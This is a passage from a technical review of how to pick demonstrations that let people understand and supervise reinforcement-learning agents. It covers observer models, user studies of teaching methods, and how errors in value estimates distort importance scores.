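| Bottom row | White cell: go up | White cell: go left | White cell: go left |

From the top right, the short route through the grey cell has a total penalty of 6 and the long route around the bottom has a total penalty of 4, so the agent goes down. Suppose an observer knows all this except the penalty for the grey cell, which they know only to be positive, and we can show them only one example.

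| Example shown | What it reveals about the grey cell's cost | Other cells the goal-inferring observer can predict for certain | Other cells the copying observer gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right, down | More than 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Bottom middle, left | More than 1 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Bottom right, left | Nothing | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Grey cell, left | Nothing | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
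| Bottom left, up | Nothing | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

An observer who infers goals should see the top right cell. The agent takes a detour of two extra steps there, so the grey cell must cost more than 3, and that settles every other move. An observer who copies would conclude from the same example that the agent always goes down, which is wrong everywhere else. This observer should see one of the three cells where the agent goes left, because left is the commonest move. (The example at the bottom right reveals nothing about the cost, because with a cheap grey cell left and up would be equally good there.)

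### Examples that pin down a goal

Because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, Brown and Niekum don't try to teach the agent's exact rewards. They work with the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, the set of all reward functions for which that policy is best. Each example narrows down the possible rewards. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a cell, with weights $w$. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then for every other action $b$

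$$w^{\top}\left(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\right) \ge 0,$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted count of each feature that the agent can expect after taking $a$ and then following its policy. In the grid, ignoring the discount, going down from the top right means entering four cells that cost 1 each, and going left means entering one of those and the grey cell. The inequality then says that the grey cell costs at least three times as much as a white one.

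Brown and Niekum turn this into an algorithm called Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT):

1. Compute the best policy for the agent's reward function and the feature counts $\mu$.
2. List the inequalities that this policy implies, and drop any that follow from the others.
3. Generate a demonstration from each possible starting state and note which inequalities it establishes.
4. Keep adding the demonstration that establishes the most inequalities still missing, until none are missing.

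In a test on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, SCOT chose about 17 single-step examples per grid. A program that learned from them by inverse reinforcement learning then chose a wrong action in 0.67% of states. An older method, which estimates by random sampling how many reward functions remain possible, stopped too early. Even with ten million samples, it chose only about eight examples, and the program that learned from them chose a wrong action in 18.6% of states. Choosing those examples took nearly three hours, compared with about one second for SCOT.

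Seventeen examples for a small grid is a lot for a person who has time to watch two clips. SCOT also assumes that the learner draws every valid conclusion from every step and that the agent's demonstrations contain no mistakes.

A learner who knows that somebody chose the examples can infer more from them, because a good teacher would have chosen different ones if the agent had different preferences. Brown and Niekum built a learner that makes this inference. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a learner that treated them as ordinary behaviour. They didn't test people, but a manager who believes that an expert picked the clips may also read meaning into what is missing. The manager could be badly misled if the program that picked them wasn't designed to convey anything by what it left out.

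### Viewers who infer inexactly

In Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, the same first author who later led the work on critical states asked what happens when the learner is a person. (The journal *Autonomous Robots* published a later version in 2019.) They model a viewer who begins with some belief about the weights $\theta$ in the robot's reward function and updates it after each example $\xi_i$:

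$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta).$$

The program picks the situations in which the robot's behaviour gives the highest probability to its true weights, $\theta^*$. It adds one example at a time, up to ten, and stops if no further example helps.

The difficult part is $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$, which is how plausible a viewer would find the robot's behaviour if it had the weights $\theta$. An exact learner rejects any $\theta$ for which the behaviour isn't perfectly optimal. People can't judge optimality that precisely, so Huang and colleagues tried looser versions. A viewer might keep every $\theta$ whose best path is close enough to the path they saw, or might only consider a $\theta$ less probable the further apart the two paths are. Closeness could be measured by the reward the paths earn, by their physical distance on the road, or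 by whether they follow the same strategy. Combining these options gives five distinct models.

The task had 21,216 variations, each with a self-driving car and one other car on a three-lane motorway. The informative variations fell into three classes, each with two strategies. When merging, for example, the car could speed up and go in front of the other car or slow down and go behind it. The exact model chose a single example, because in that situation every other candidate $\theta$ would have produced at least a slightly different path. That example is enough for an ideal learner, but a person can't see a difference of a few centimetres in the path.

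Before recruiting anyone, Huang and colleagues tested what happened when the program's model of the learner was wrong. They built seven simulated learners and gave each one the examples selected for the others. Every learner did best with the examples selected for its own model, though the exact learner did equally well with all of them, even random ones. Examples chosen on the assumption that viewers compare physical paths worked fairly well for every learner, so that assumption is the safest guess when nobody knows how the viewers think.

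They then showed the examples to 191 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, of whom 161 passed an attention check. In each of six new traffic situations, participants picked the path that best matched the car's style from four options and rated their confidence. Their score was the confidence rating if they were right and its negative if they were wrong. The model that keeps any $\theta$ whose path is physically close to the observed one performed best. Most of the other loose models did little better than the exact one, although they produced more examples. The number of examples had almost no relation to performance ($r = 0.03$).

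| Comparison of people's scores | $p$-value |
|---|---|
| Best loose model against the exact model | 0.025 |
| Best loose model against random situations | 0.23 |
| One random example of each strategy against random situations | 0.159 |
| Best loose model, with every strategy covered, against random situations | 0.049 |

Choosing examples with the best observer model did not clearly beat showing eight random situations (second row). Huang and colleagues found a reason in the participants' answers. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car but never behind one did worse on a test where it merged behind than people who had seen neither, apparently because they assumed the car always merged in front. So Huang and colleagues required the summary to include every strategy and tested this change on new participants (last two rows).

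The evidence for the combined method is weak. Huang and colleagues picked the best of five models using the same participants' scores that they then compared with the exact model, which biases the comparison in favour of the chosen model. With four comparisons, a standard correction would require a $p$-value of about 0.0125, and none of them meets it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this only for the final result. They also report a near-significant benefit of covering every strategy, with $F(1,107) = 1.82$ and $p = 0.07$, but that $F$ value corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.18. The figures agree if 1.82 is a $t$ value. The finding about one-sided examples is stronger. People's scores in each test class correlated closely ($r = 0.83$) with a count that rose if they had seen the tested strategy and fell if they had seen only its opposite.

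This is hard to explain if we assume the viewer infers goals, because such a viewer should never do worse after seeing a true example. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first guess which strategy the car will follow and then imagine its path.

### When the model doesn't match the viewer

Lage and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong observer model more directly, by building summaries for both kinds of observer and testing each summary on both kinds. For the goal-inferring observer, they chose clips with SCOT and added random ones where needed to reach a fixed length. For the copying observer, they used a model that links all states in a network, with stronger links between more similar states, and spreads the known actions along the links. Their program adds the example that most reduces the number of wrong predictions in the states it hasn't shown.

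The comparison used three simulations: a random grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man maze and a model of HIV treatment, where an agent decides which of two drugs to give from six blood measurements. When each learner had the summary made for it, the goal-inferring learner was more accurate in the grid and the copying learner was more accurate in the other two. In almost every case, a learner did much better with its own summary than with the other one, though in Pac-Man the goal-inferring learner did about as well with either.

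Lage and colleagues then showed the HIV and grid summaries to 147 people. Each person saw one summary and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the simulated learners and for the people.

| Task | Summary made for | Simulated copying learner | Simulated goal-inferring learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
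| HIV treatment | Goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Coloured grid | Copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Coloured grid | Goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

A random guess would be right 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid. In the HIV task, the summary made for copying was clearly better ($p < 0.001$). It also matched how people said they had worked, since 78% described comparing new patients with the examples and only one person described reasoning about what the drugs were for. However, one HIV summary showed 12 separate states and the other showed four sequences of three, so the layout may explain part of the gap.

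The grid results are less encouraging for observer models. There, 27% of people described inferring a goal, 15% described copying, and the rest gave descriptions too vague to classify. The people who inferred a goal got 66% right, and those who copied got 27%. According to the simulation, the first group should have done far better with the summary made for them, but the choice of summary made no difference. That group had only 20 people, too few to detect a modest effect, but the simulation predicts a difference between 22% and 100%.

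The features people paid attention to may explain why. Lage and colleagues told participants that the agent chose its moves only by the colour of the tiles, yet some concluded that it was heading for the centre of the screen. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts. An observer model has to capture both how a person generalises and what they consider similar, and the second may be harder to get right.

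### What the viewer already expects

A demonstration is most useful when it surprises the viewer, and what surprises them depends on what they have already seen. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) adapted SCOT to people by preferring simple demonstrations and ones that make patterns easy to spot. The follow-up, *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), also accounted for the viewer's expectations.

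In one example, a delivery robot is penalised as much for crossing mud as for taking three steps. Viewers first see the robot take two extra steps to avoid mud, so they learn that it dislikes mud but not how much. Many would then expect it to avoid mud even if that took four extra steps. Showing the robot going straight through instead would correct them and show that the penalty for mud is no more than that for four steps. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can overlook the value of this demonstration because it compares the robot's path only with paths that deviate by one action and then return to the robot's policy, the same comparison that defines an action value. None of those paths includes the long detour the viewer expects.

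Lee and colleagues sample the reward functions the viewer might still believe in, plan the path each one implies, and choose the demonstration that would rule out the most reward functions. They then update their estimate of the viewer's beliefs and repeat. They also use this estimate to measure how hard a test question is. A question is hard if few of the remaining reward functions lead to the right answer.

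In a test of this approach, 216 people watched demonstrations in three simple games and predicted the robot's path in new ones. The measure of difficulty worked well, as people were right on 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. People shown demonstrations chosen by the new method did better on hard tests (44% against 37%, $p = 0.048$) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%, $p = 0.002$), with no significant difference overall. They also reported more mental effort.

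The loss on easy tests came from one version of the method. When the demonstrations introduced the features of the reward a few at a time, people got 91% of the easy tests right, the same as with the best version of the older method. When the demonstrations introduced all the features together, people got 75% right. Lee and colleagues think viewers may not have understood the first few demonstrations because they were too different from what viewers expected. Always showing the most informative example therefore doesn't necessarily teach people well.

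Lee and colleagues based these estimates on what a typical viewer should believe, without checking what each viewer did believe. The later *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) uses tests to check. It keeps a large set of possible beliefs about the agent's rewards, changes their weights after each demonstration and each test answer, and chooses the next demonstration to fill the gaps that the tests reveal. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same kind of model but shows every participant in its study the same series of examples, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

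Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, replaced reward functions with a list of candidate policies. Their program asks the viewer what the robot will do in a few well-chosen states, infers which candidates the viewer believes in, and then picks examples that raise the viewer's belief in the true one. It also allows for examples that the viewer misunderstands. If $p_c$ is the probability that the viewer understands an example $e$, the new belief in a candidate $\pi_i$ is

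$$b(\pi_i \mid e) = p_c\, P(\pi_i \mid e \text{ understood}) + (1 - p_c)\, b(\pi_i).$$

Suppose a viewer gives the true policy a probability of 0.2, and an example rules out all the others. A perfect learner would raise that probability to 1. With $p_c = 0.5$, the program predicts that the viewer will raise it only to 0.6, so it may show another example of the same thing. Such repeats, which the diversity rules are meant to remove, can help a viewer who did not learn from the first example.

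In a preliminary test with 33 people, Qian and colleagues told each person the robot's goal in words and checked whether the program could recover that belief from the quizzes. It identified the exact policy for 12 people in a rescue task but only two in a navigation task, often choosing a nearly identical policy instead. The written goal, rather than the quizzes, may have been the problem in the navigation task, because people who had read it answered only about six of 12 questions correctly. People may therefore misunderstand written descriptions, even though 75.5% of participants in *From Actions to Words* preferred written summaries to clips.

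In the main study, 30 students first learned one robot policy and then a changed version of it. Half of them saw examples chosen for them individually. When ranking the robot's goals, this half scored 86% in the navigation task and 88% in the rescue task, while the others scored 71% and 77%. They also scored higher when predicting single actions, but Qian and colleagues claim a significant improvement only for the questions about goals. With 15 students per group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The method also needs a list of candidate policies that includes the true policy and the viewer's misconceptions. The list for the rescue task had 24 policies, one for each possible order of four jobs, but nobody could write such a list for a car in traffic.

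### Deciding when to take over

Predicting every action equally well may be the wrong aim for someone who supervises an agent. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, study a person who can take control for $h$ steps at a cost $c$. Taking over in state $s$ is worthwhile if

$$V^{\text{human},h}(s) - V(s) > c,$$

where the first term is the expected reward if the person acts for $h$ steps and the agent then continues. If a manager who knows the best action takes over from the delivery robot for one step, the gain is the robot's regret, which is 7 in the unfamiliar room and zero everywhere else. Taking over is therefore worthwhile only in that room, and only if it costs less than 7.

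Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. This situation is common, so a summary that aims to reproduce the whole policy would include it, although no passenger needs to intervene. They propose three scores for a candidate summary. The first two use several neural networks trained on the summary alone to estimate the agent's action values, and compare them with networks trained on all the recordings. One compares how much the networks within each group disagree, and the other measures how far apart the two groups' average estimates are. The third uses a program trained on the summary to copy the agent, and averages the logarithm of the probability it gives to the agent's real actions in other recordings. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines parts of the best summaries found so far, then searches for the summary with the best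 score.

They tested only the third score on people. Their agent drove well in three lanes of a simulated motorway but only accelerated or only slowed down in the leftmost one. The 160 participants saw a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score, then chose in which of two paused scenes they should take over. People who saw the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often ($p = 0.02$).

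This is encouraging, but the comparison was with a deliberately poor summary, so we can't tell whether random clips or clips chosen by the best–worst gap would have done as well. The third score is also an ordinary measure of how well the policy can be reproduced. It counts the empty road as often as the car drives on it, so it has the weakness that Menkes and colleagues describe. In an earlier pilot study, people who had seen a summary containing a collision tended to match the agent to other scenes of collisions, whatever the agent's speed or habit of changing lanes, and none of the three scores allows for this.

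### The cost of doing without an importance score

Choosing states with a model of the viewer doesn't require deciding whether importance is better measured by policy entropy or by the gap between the best and worst action values. If the model assumes the viewer copies the agent, it needs only the agent's recorded actions, so errors in the agent's value estimates can't distort the choice of states.

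But a summary that lets a viewer predict behaviour perfectly may still leave out what the manager needs to know. The delivery robot's highest-valued action is forward in all five states where the choice matters. After one clip of the corridor, a viewer who copies the action they saw would predict all five correctly, so the program would not need to show anything else. The manager would know that the robot goes forward in the unfamiliar room, but not that this is a mistake, unless they already knew the room well enough to judge.

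A viewer who infers goals by inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the agent's actions are the best ones for its goals, or nearly so. If the robot goes forward in the unfamiliar room because it has learned the wrong values, this viewer would wrongly conclude from the clip that it wants something there.

Either way, the program relies on an assumption about people that may be false for a particular viewer and may change with the task, as it did between the HIV patients and the coloured grid. But the designer can easily check the assumption before relying on a summary, by asking a few viewers to predict the agent's actions in situations they haven't seen and comparing their mistakes with the ones the model predicted.

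## Errors in the agent's value estimates

Rules that model a viewer who copies the agent can work without action values, but rules based on the gaps between action values need them, and no agent learns its action values exactly. The delivery robot's values are wrong in only one room, which is unusual. A neural network's estimates contain some error in every state.

Take a state where all the actions are worth the same, so that every gap should be zero. Suppose the estimate for each action has its own normally distributed error, independent of the others, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest estimate is then the one with the largest positive error, so the gaps are positive on average:

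| Actions | Best–worst gap | Best–mean gap | Best–second gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2.06\sigma$ | $1.03\sigma$ | $0.73\sigma$ |
| 10 | $3.08\sigma$ | $1.54\sigma$ | $0.54\sigma$ |
| 100 | $5.02\sigma$ | $2.51\sigma$ | $0.36\sigma$ |

On average, the best–worst gap is twice the best–mean gap because the lowest estimate is as far below the mean as the highest is above it. Adding actions widens both gaps because extreme errors become more likely, but it shrinks the best–second gap because more estimates fall near the highest one. If $\sigma$ were 4, an ordinary stretch of corridor would have an average best–worst gap of about 8, as large as the gap at the narrow door.

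These figures assume independent errors, but some inflation occurs without that assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that when $m$ actions have equal true value and the errors in their estimates average zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. Since the errors average zero, this excess is the best–mean gap. With four actions and $C = 1$, it is at least 0.58. The minimum occurs when three estimates are 0.58 too high and the fourth is 1.73 too low. The best–worst gap is then 2.31, entirely because of error, while the best–second gap is correctly zero.

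### Why the top of the ranking is the worst place for errors

A summary shows the few highest-scoring states out of thousands, and these tend to be the states with the largest errors. In 10,000 states with four equally good actions and independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gap between the best and worst estimates is $2.06\sigma$, but the five largest gaps are all about $5.5\sigma$ or more. A viewer would see five moments when the choice of action made no difference. Errors in neighbouring frames of a real recording are usually similar, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

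When some states really matter more than others, the top scores reflect both real importance and error. If the true scores and the errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, on average half of a score's distance above the mean is error.

Errors do more damage when they are larger in some states than in others. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 in 9,900 of the states and 3 in the other 100, which the agent rarely visits, and all actions in a state are still equally good. The highest score among the 9,900 is about 6 and the fifth highest among the 100 is about 11, so all five clips would come from the 1% of states where the agent has the least experience. This might help a manager who is looking for unfamiliar places, but it isn't reliable, because a network may also give similar, plausible values to the actions in an unfamiliar state, as happens with the robot in the unfamiliar room.

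### Actions the agent hardly ever takes

Basic Q-learning corrects an action's value only when the agent takes that action. If the robot takes a random action on 5% of its training steps and its best action otherwise, it goes forward at the stair edge about 77 times for every time it goes back. It is at the stair edge on 30 steps in every 1,000, so it goes back there about once in 2,700 steps. If its estimate for going back starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the estimate is -5 after one fall and about -26 after seven. The best–worst gap at the stair edge is then 36 instead of 60. If training is so careful that the robot never goes back there, the estimate stays at 0 and the stair edge, the most dangerous place, scores only 10, the same as the junction.

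An agent corrects an overestimate that makes an action look like the best choice, because it takes the action and learns what it is worth. It has no reason to retry an action whose estimate is too low, so that error remains. The lowest estimates in a state are therefore often the least reliable, and the best–worst gap depends on the lowest one. Huber and colleagues dropped this gap for Atari Pac-Man because they suspected that the values of neglected actions were arbitrarily low.

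A more flexible network doesn't necessarily solve this. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with ten actions that had identical true values. For each action, they fitted a curve to the exact values at a sample of states, leaving out a different pair of neighbouring states each time. Curves flexible enough to pass through every sampled point were less accurate at other states than stiffer ones, and the highest of the ten flexible curves overestimated the true value by more. Similarly, a network may accurately estimate the value of what the agent usually does and still be wrong about what it never does.

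An error that is the same for every action in a state cancels when one action's value is subtracted from another's. If the robot overvalued every action at the junction by 5, the gaps between them would stay the same. But the junction's state value would rise from 10 to 15, which could create a false turning point for the rules that look for local maxima.

Q-learning seldom overestimates all actions equally. Each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, and noise inflates that estimate. Suppose an agent in a corner has four equally good actions. Going left leads to a rarely visited place where $\sigma$ is 3, and the other actions lead to familiar places where $\sigma$ is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the update adds about 2.8 to the estimated value of going left and about 0.1 to the others. This creates a gap of about 2.7 between going left and the other actions, even though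 all four are equally good.

To measure the overestimation, van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on Atari games, using six random seeds for each game. In the six games they plotted, the standard algorithm's final value estimates were consistently, and sometimes vastly, higher than the rewards the trained agents collected. They proposed Double DQN, which chooses the best next action with one network and estimates its value with another. Its estimates were much closer to the true values, although *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial. Septon and colleagues sensibly used Double DQN for the agents they summarised.

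But Double DQN corrects the values used in training. Computing a gap afterwards still involves picking the highest of several noisy estimates, so the inflation in the table remains. A program could remove it with the same idea, by picking the best and worst actions with one network and taking their values from a second, separately trained one. If all the actions are equally good and the two networks' errors are independent, the expected gap is then zero. No summary method seems to do this yet.

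### What the robot doesn't know

In the unfamiliar room, the estimated best–worst gap is 2 and the true gap is 48. Almost all of the difference comes from the estimated value of going back. Correcting that estimate alone, from 4 to -40, would raise the gap to 46. The room would then be one of the manager's two clips, and the manager would see the robot mistakenly go forward.

No formula could pick out this room from the robot's estimates alone. Suppose another room has true values of 6, 5, 5 and 4, which match the robot's estimates for both rooms. Any score computed from those estimates, such as a gap, the variance or the entropy of a softmax policy, is the same for both rooms, even though a wrong move is harmless in the other room and disastrous in this one. Telling them apart takes other information, such as the number of visits, the disagreement among several networks or the result of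 actually going back.

The robot's regret, calculated from its own value estimates, is also zero in both rooms. A score based on the agent's values can therefore show how the agent handles dangers it has learned about, but can't be used to identify dangers it hasn't. These unknown dangers are the false negatives that Huang and colleagues want a supervisor to watch for.

### Evidence from real agents

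Viewers had no clear preference for HIGHLIGHTS clips of the less trained agents, and Amir and Amir offered two explanations. One was that these agents' $Q$-values were less accurate, "potentially making the summaries less useful", and the other was that weak agents have few skills to show. Both explanations fit the result equally well, and Amir and Amir didn't measure the accuracy of any agent's values.

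To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could record the agent trained on 200 games, then choose clips from that recording twice, once using its own $Q$-values and once using those of the agent trained on 2,000 games. If inaccurate values were the problem, the second set of clips should be more useful, even though both sets would show the same weak agent. Nobody seems to have tried this.

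Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to checking the scores directly. They trained two agents on each of two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. One agent learned action values, and they scored its states by the best–worst gap. The other learned action probabilities, and they scored its states by the difference between its highest and lowest log-probabilities. For 1,000 games of each agent, they picked a moment, replaced the next few actions with random ones and measured how much reward the agent lost on average.

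The importance scores had a "noisy, weak relationship" with the measured losses. In Beamrider, the probability-learning agent lost almost nothing at many of the highest-scoring moments, even after four random actions. In Pong, the same kind of agent won by an average of 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21, yet its network seemed to underestimate the importance of a range of moments in the middle of the scale. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore still produce misleading scores and a poor summary.

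The scores still contained useful information. Grushin and colleagues looked at the last step before the agent died in 100 games of Beamrider. If the scores were unrelated to danger, about 5% of these steps would be among the top 5% of scores. The actual figure was 22% for the agent with action values and 47% for the other agent. A viewer who watched only the top 5% of moments by the best–worst gap would miss the last step in about four-fifths of the deaths of the agent with action values.

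The formula itself may explain part of the weak relationship. If an agent always takes its best action, the expected loss from one random action is the best–mean gap, not the best–worst gap. These two gaps can rank states differently even when the agent's values are exact, as they do for the robot's door and junction. A poor match in the experiment can therefore come from either the formula or errors in the agent's values.

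No published study seems to have tested how stable highlights are. A study could train the same kind of agent with several random seeds, score one shared recording with each agent's values, and count how many of the top clips match. It could also compare saved copies from different points in training, or different value networks for the same policy. Without such tests, nobody can say how much of a typical summary would change if the developers trained the agent again.

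### Remedies that keep a value function

Switching to the best–second gap is the easiest remedy. It has the smallest inflation in the table of pure noise, and it is unaffected by the neglected actions at the bottom of the ranking. But the gap is often small, and small differences between estimates are unreliable. If two actions differ by 0.1 and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates put them in the right order only 53% of the time. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) similarly found that its value network correctly ordered only 57% of the 195 pairs of candidate actions it rated differently, with a median difference of 0.008 between the two ratings. The best–second gap is therefore most reliable when it is large relative to the error, as at the narrow door. It doesn't help with unknown dangers, since it leaves out the action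 that leads to disaster in the unfamiliar room.

Averaging several agents' action values reduces noise if their errors are independent. Averaging four agents halves the error, so in a state with four equally good actions the average gap between the highest and lowest estimates falls from $2.06\sigma$ to $1.03\sigma$. Amir and Amir suggested averaging the agents' importance scores instead, which helps less. It halves the gap's random variation from $0.88\sigma$ to $0.44\sigma$, but the average gap stays at $2.06\sigma$ because each agent's gap is already inflated. It is better to average the action values before computing the gap.

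Averaging values from several agents requires a common scale, and *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the difficulty of comparing values between agents as a weakness of summary methods. Even after rescaling, each agent's values assume that it will keep following its own policy. If one agent recovers easily from a slip and another doesn't, the average of their values describes neither agent. Agents trained in the same way also tend to avoid the same places, so they can share errors that averaging won't remove. If four robots all value going back in the unfamiliar room at 4, the average is 4 whether or not that is accurate.

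A stronger reference agent's values may be a better guide than the agent's own. When researchers tested ways of advising a Pac-Man student, the best rule used the teacher's gap rather than the student's. A reference agent also makes regret useful, because its values can reveal that the agent under review chose badly. But those values describe what would happen if the reference agent took over after the action. A strong Pac-Man player might escape from a corner where the weaker agent would die, so its values could make the corner look safe. The reference agent may also have little experience of the situations that weak play leads to, which would make its estimates unreliable in the moments that matter most to the summary.

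Amitai and Amir compare the agent with a second one, which doesn't have to be stronger. Their program runs the first agent and checks at every step what the second would do. When the two choose differently, it lets the second agent act for a few steps, then returns it to the point of disagreement. This would find the unfamiliar room if the second robot preferred to go left there, even if the first robot's estimated gap was tiny.

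However, their score for ranking disagreements still depends on both agents' values. It adds the two agents' rescaled values for each end state, then takes the difference between the two totals. Suppose the first robot values the state reached by going forward at 0.9 and the one reached by going left at 0.5, while the second robot's values are the reverse. Both totals are 1.4, so the score is zero, although one robot must be badly wrong. Because the score is high when both agents agree which outcome is better, it can miss their most serious disagreements.

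The program can use an ensemble of networks to discount noisy gaps. It computes the gap with each network, then subtracts two standard deviations from the average to get a lower bound. A state scores high only if the networks agree that the gap is large. This should remove many of the false alarms that the selection effect produces, but it also ranks the unfamiliar room low. Suppose five networks estimate the room's action values, and their averages are the robot's usual estimates of 6, 5, 5 and 4.

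| Network | Forward | Left | Right | Back | Best–worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |

The average gap is 6.4 with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the lower bound is 0.1. If the networks agree almost perfectly everywhere else, the room ranks below the corridor. Adding two standard deviations instead gives an upper bound of 12.7, which puts the room second, behind the stair edge. The lower bound suits a manager who wants to see the dangers the robot has learned about, and the upper bound suits one who is looking for what it might have missed. A manager with time for only two clips could take one from each ranking.

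Nobody seems to have tested either bound as a way of choosing clips. Menkes and colleagues used ensembles to score whole summaries. They trained the ensembles on recordings because they didn't assume access to the agent's own values, so someone who didn't train the agent could build an ensemble too. But a recording in which the robot never goes back contains no evidence of what happens when it does. Even the upper bound of 12.7 is far below the true gap of 48. Training more networks on the same recording wouldn't reliably correct this, so somebody has to try the action, preferably in a simulator.

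## Measuring importance from outcomes

We can measure what going back in the unfamiliar room is worth by putting the robot there, making it go back, and seeing how the rest of the run turns out. Doing this for every action gives an outcome-based importance score. The score doesn't use the robot's own $Q$-values, so errors in them can affect it only through what the robot does after the forced action.

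### Forcing an action and running on

The procedure has four steps:

1. Save the full state of the simulator at the chosen moment, together with any memory the agent carries from earlier steps.
2. Restore that state, force an action $a$, and let the agent act as usual until the run ends.
3. Add up the discounted reward from the chosen moment onwards.
4. Repeat this $m$ times for each action, because chance events may change the result.

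The estimate for each action is the average over its runs:

$$\hat{G}(s,a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} G^{(j)}(s,a).$$

On average, this estimate equals the true action value, which a value network also tries to learn. Its typical error after $m$ runs is $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the result between runs. When the robot is on its way to an office whose occupant is out half the time, $\sigma$ is 10, so ten runs per action leave an error of about 3.2. If all four actions are equally good, the gap between the highest and lowest averages will still be about 6.5, for the same reason that noise inflates the gaps computed from a network. Unlike a network's errors, this noise shrinks predictably with more runs. A thousand runs per action would reduce the gap to about 0.65.

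Scoring 1,000 recorded moments with four actions and ten runs per action takes 40,000 runs, or eight million steps if each run lasts 200. A program could avoid most of these runs by using a score that takes little compute to pick 50 candidates and running the simulator only for those. But if that score comes from the agent's own values, the program may discard the unfamiliar room before simulating it.

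If the agent is a language model, it may be possible to estimate the worth of its actions from fewer runs. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), a second language model reads what happened after a given state and writes advice for the agent. The method estimates the worth of each action from how much the advice changes the agent's probability of taking it. In a small world where the agent fetches a key and then opens a door, this needed about a hundredth of the runs that plain averaging did. The estimate depends on the second model giving good advice.

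A simulator that can return to a saved state is usually essential, because sending a real robot down the stairs ten times to measure the damage is impractical. The scores are only as accurate as the simulator. If its designer left out the hazard behind the unfamiliar room, going back there will appear harmless in the runs.

### Three measures that disagree at the stairs

The same set of runs can answer different questions. Write $a_\pi$ for the action the agent usually takes in $s$. The cost of the worst forced action is

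$$G(s,a_\pi) - \min_a G(s,a),$$

the expected cost of a random action is

$$G(s,a_\pi) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a G(s,a),$$

and the spread that comes from the agent's own choices is the standard deviation of $G(s,a)$ when the agent draws $a$ from its policy:

$$\operatorname{std}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[G(s,a)\right].$$

The table gives all three for the delivery robot, assuming enough runs to measure the true values. In the last column, the robot draws one action using the softmax formula at a temperature of 1 and then always takes the action it rates highest.

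| State | Worst forced action | Random action | Robot's own sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair edge | 60 | 15.05 | 0.05 |
| Unfamiliar room | 41 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| Junction with two good routes | 10 | 5.03 | 0.08 |
| Narrow door | 8 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Dead battery | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unfamiliar room is now one of the manager's two clips on every measure, because the result of going back comes from the simulator rather than the robot's estimate.

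The stair edge has the highest score in the first two columns, but its spread under the robot's sampling is smaller than the corridor's, because at that spot the robot almost never goes back and its other three actions have nearly the same result. If the robot always took its highest-rated action, the last column would be zero in every state. The spread therefore measures how much the robot's variability affects tonight's deliveries, and it is a poor guide to how dangerous a place is.

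The loss from taking the worst action is as sensitive to a single absurd action as the best–worst gap. The runs also show the robot's regret in the unfamiliar room, without needing a better agent for comparison.

All three measures assume that the agent deviates once and then behaves normally. One random move in the corridor lowers the robot's return by 0.15 on average, but a robot that moved at random throughout the corridor might never deliver anything.

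### Learning importance from recordings

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, score the steps of a run without forcing any actions. Their method needs only recordings of the states, the actions and the final reward. A neural network summarises each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, relates the steps to one another within a run and across runs. This gives a number $f_t$ for each time step, and a linear model predicts the final reward from them:

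$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t.$$

The weight $w_t$ is the importance of time step $t$. In the basic version, the weights are the same for every run. This suits games that follow a similar timetable each time, but it suits the delivery robot less well, because the robot may reach the stairs at step 40 one night and step 90 the next. Guo and colleagues therefore also look for steps in a particular run that are closely related to the important ones, and describe a version whose weights vary from run to run.

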